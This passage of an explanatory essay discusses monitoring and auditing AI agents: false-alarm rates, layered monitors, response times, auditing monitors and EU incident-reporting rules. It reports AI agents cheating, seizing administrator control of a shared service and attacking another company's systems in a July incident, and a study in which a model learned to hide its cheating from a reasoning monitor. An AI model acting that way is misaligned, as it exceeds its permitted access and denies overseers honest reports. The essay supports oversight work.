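The terms narrowed the findings further. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it responded or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a rare first-hand description of how an auditor's need for future access can shape a report.

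### False alarms and other limits

When harm is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system handles 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they will need over 800 hours to find the 9 harmful sessions.

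The usual answer is to add a second monitor that is slower and more careful. If it reviews the 10,000 alarms and keeps 90 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the false ones, people will have about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones to read. That is manageable, but the calculation holds only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the model's written reasoning, one misleading sentence may cause both to make the same mistake.

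A monitor that reads one session at a time can also miss harm that builds up across many sessions. In July, one agent's odd file name might have looked harmless until somebody read it alongside the messages from other agents.

False alarms also reduce privacy. In the example, staff would read roughly 10,000 innocent people's conversations to find nine harmful ones. A developer can remove names and delete conversations quickly, but quick deletion destroys evidence. The investigation of the July attack depended partly on records from May. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of the developer's internal tests much longer than customers' conversations, since the tests involve little personal data.

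Monitoring also costs money. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation came to about $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring should be far cheaper because it usually looks for known warning signs instead of reconstructing a complicated event. But a developer has to pay for it on every run. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

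Some harm happens too fast for people to stop. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough to limit the damage in July, when the attack grew over many hours, but it would be far too slow for an agent that deletes a database or sends a payment. Those actions need a check before they happen. One of OpenAI's products has an optional mode in which another model reviews actions that require extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it examined. Checks like this slow the agent down and will sometimes block harmless work.

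Finally, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only while the reasoning is readable and honest. The July agents wrote openly about their attempts to cheat, but the investigators found many passages hard to understand without a lot of context. Developers can also make the reasoning less honest by accident. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With strong penalties, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers therefore have good reason not to train a model against the monitor they rely on, even though this means tolerating some objectionable reasoning.

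### Auditing the monitor

An auditor can make monitoring more trustworthy by testing it. In March 2026, METR tried to defeat Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. It has also built a prototype test of whether monitors can catch agents secretly doing a side task, and whether agents can evade the monitors.

A simple version of such an audit would plant 100 harmful sessions among ordinary ones. If the monitor flagged 90, the auditor could estimate that it catches about 83 to 95 percent of that kind of harm. The auditor should also measure how long staff take to respond and check whether they stop the activity. An alert that staff set aside doesn't count as detection under the deterrence condition.

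Checking where the monitor runs is just as important. OpenAI's reasoning monitors could have scored very well in a planted test before July and still been useless for ExploitGym, because nobody had turned them on there. An auditor could ask for a list of every place where a capable model can use tools, compare it with computing records to find omissions, and check which entries have a working monitor.

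Brundage and colleagues suggest that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. Auditors would examine a company's decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year, with an extra review after a large training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the things that change fastest, such as a model's settings and the way customers use it. At OpenAI, the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service would have been a sensible trigger for an extra review. Before the restart on 7 July, a reviewer with the power to keep the tests switched off might have asked what the agents had been writing to each other.

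Reviews like this depend on incident reports. After the attack, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder). The investigators would try to find out what motivated the behaviour and how training had produced those motives, two questions the July agreement had left out.

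The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring once its rules for those systems apply. They will have to plan how to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the law. They will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, but within 10 days if someone has died and within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

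The legal deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk systems generally start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company whose weak monitoring delays discovery has longer to report. In July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack the day after it found evidence of its involvement, but more than a week after the attack began. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so an attack by a model that its developer never planned to release could fall outside these duties, even if it damaged another company's systems.

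### Choosing the mix

A behaviour audit is better than monitoring at finding faults before they hurt anyone. A hospital that relied on monitoring alone would discover that a model misses sepsis only after it had missed cases in real patients. An auditor can also change one factor and hold the rest constant, as the tester did by asking a chatbot the same housing questions in English and Swahili. In real use, Swahili speakers may ask different questions, so a gap in error rates is harder to interpret. Outsiders can repeat a behaviour audit without reading anyone's private conversations or trusting the developer's logs.

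Audits should get most of the effort where a single failure would be intolerable or where people will soon use a system in a new way. Monitoring should get more where failures are frequent but individually small, or where the system changes every few weeks. Agents that work for days with access to real tools need a lot of both.

Developers could estimate how many serious faults both methods miss by recording how they discovered each known one. Suppose audits find 40 faults in a year and monitoring finds 30, with 12 found by both. If the two methods find faults independently, the total number is about 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together they found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, because both methods easily find obvious faults. But if most of the serious faults turned up only in monitoring, developers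 would have good reason to move money there, and the reverse would be a reason to pay for more audits.

Developers could also publish the failure rates they expect before releasing a model, then compare them with the rates that monitoring finds afterwards. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is well suited to this. If its forecasts were usually within a factor of two for ordinary failures, developers could safely monitor those less and watch more closely for failures that no test had predicted. An outside auditor should check both sets of numbers, because a developer could make its forecasts look accurate by not looking hard for failures after the release.
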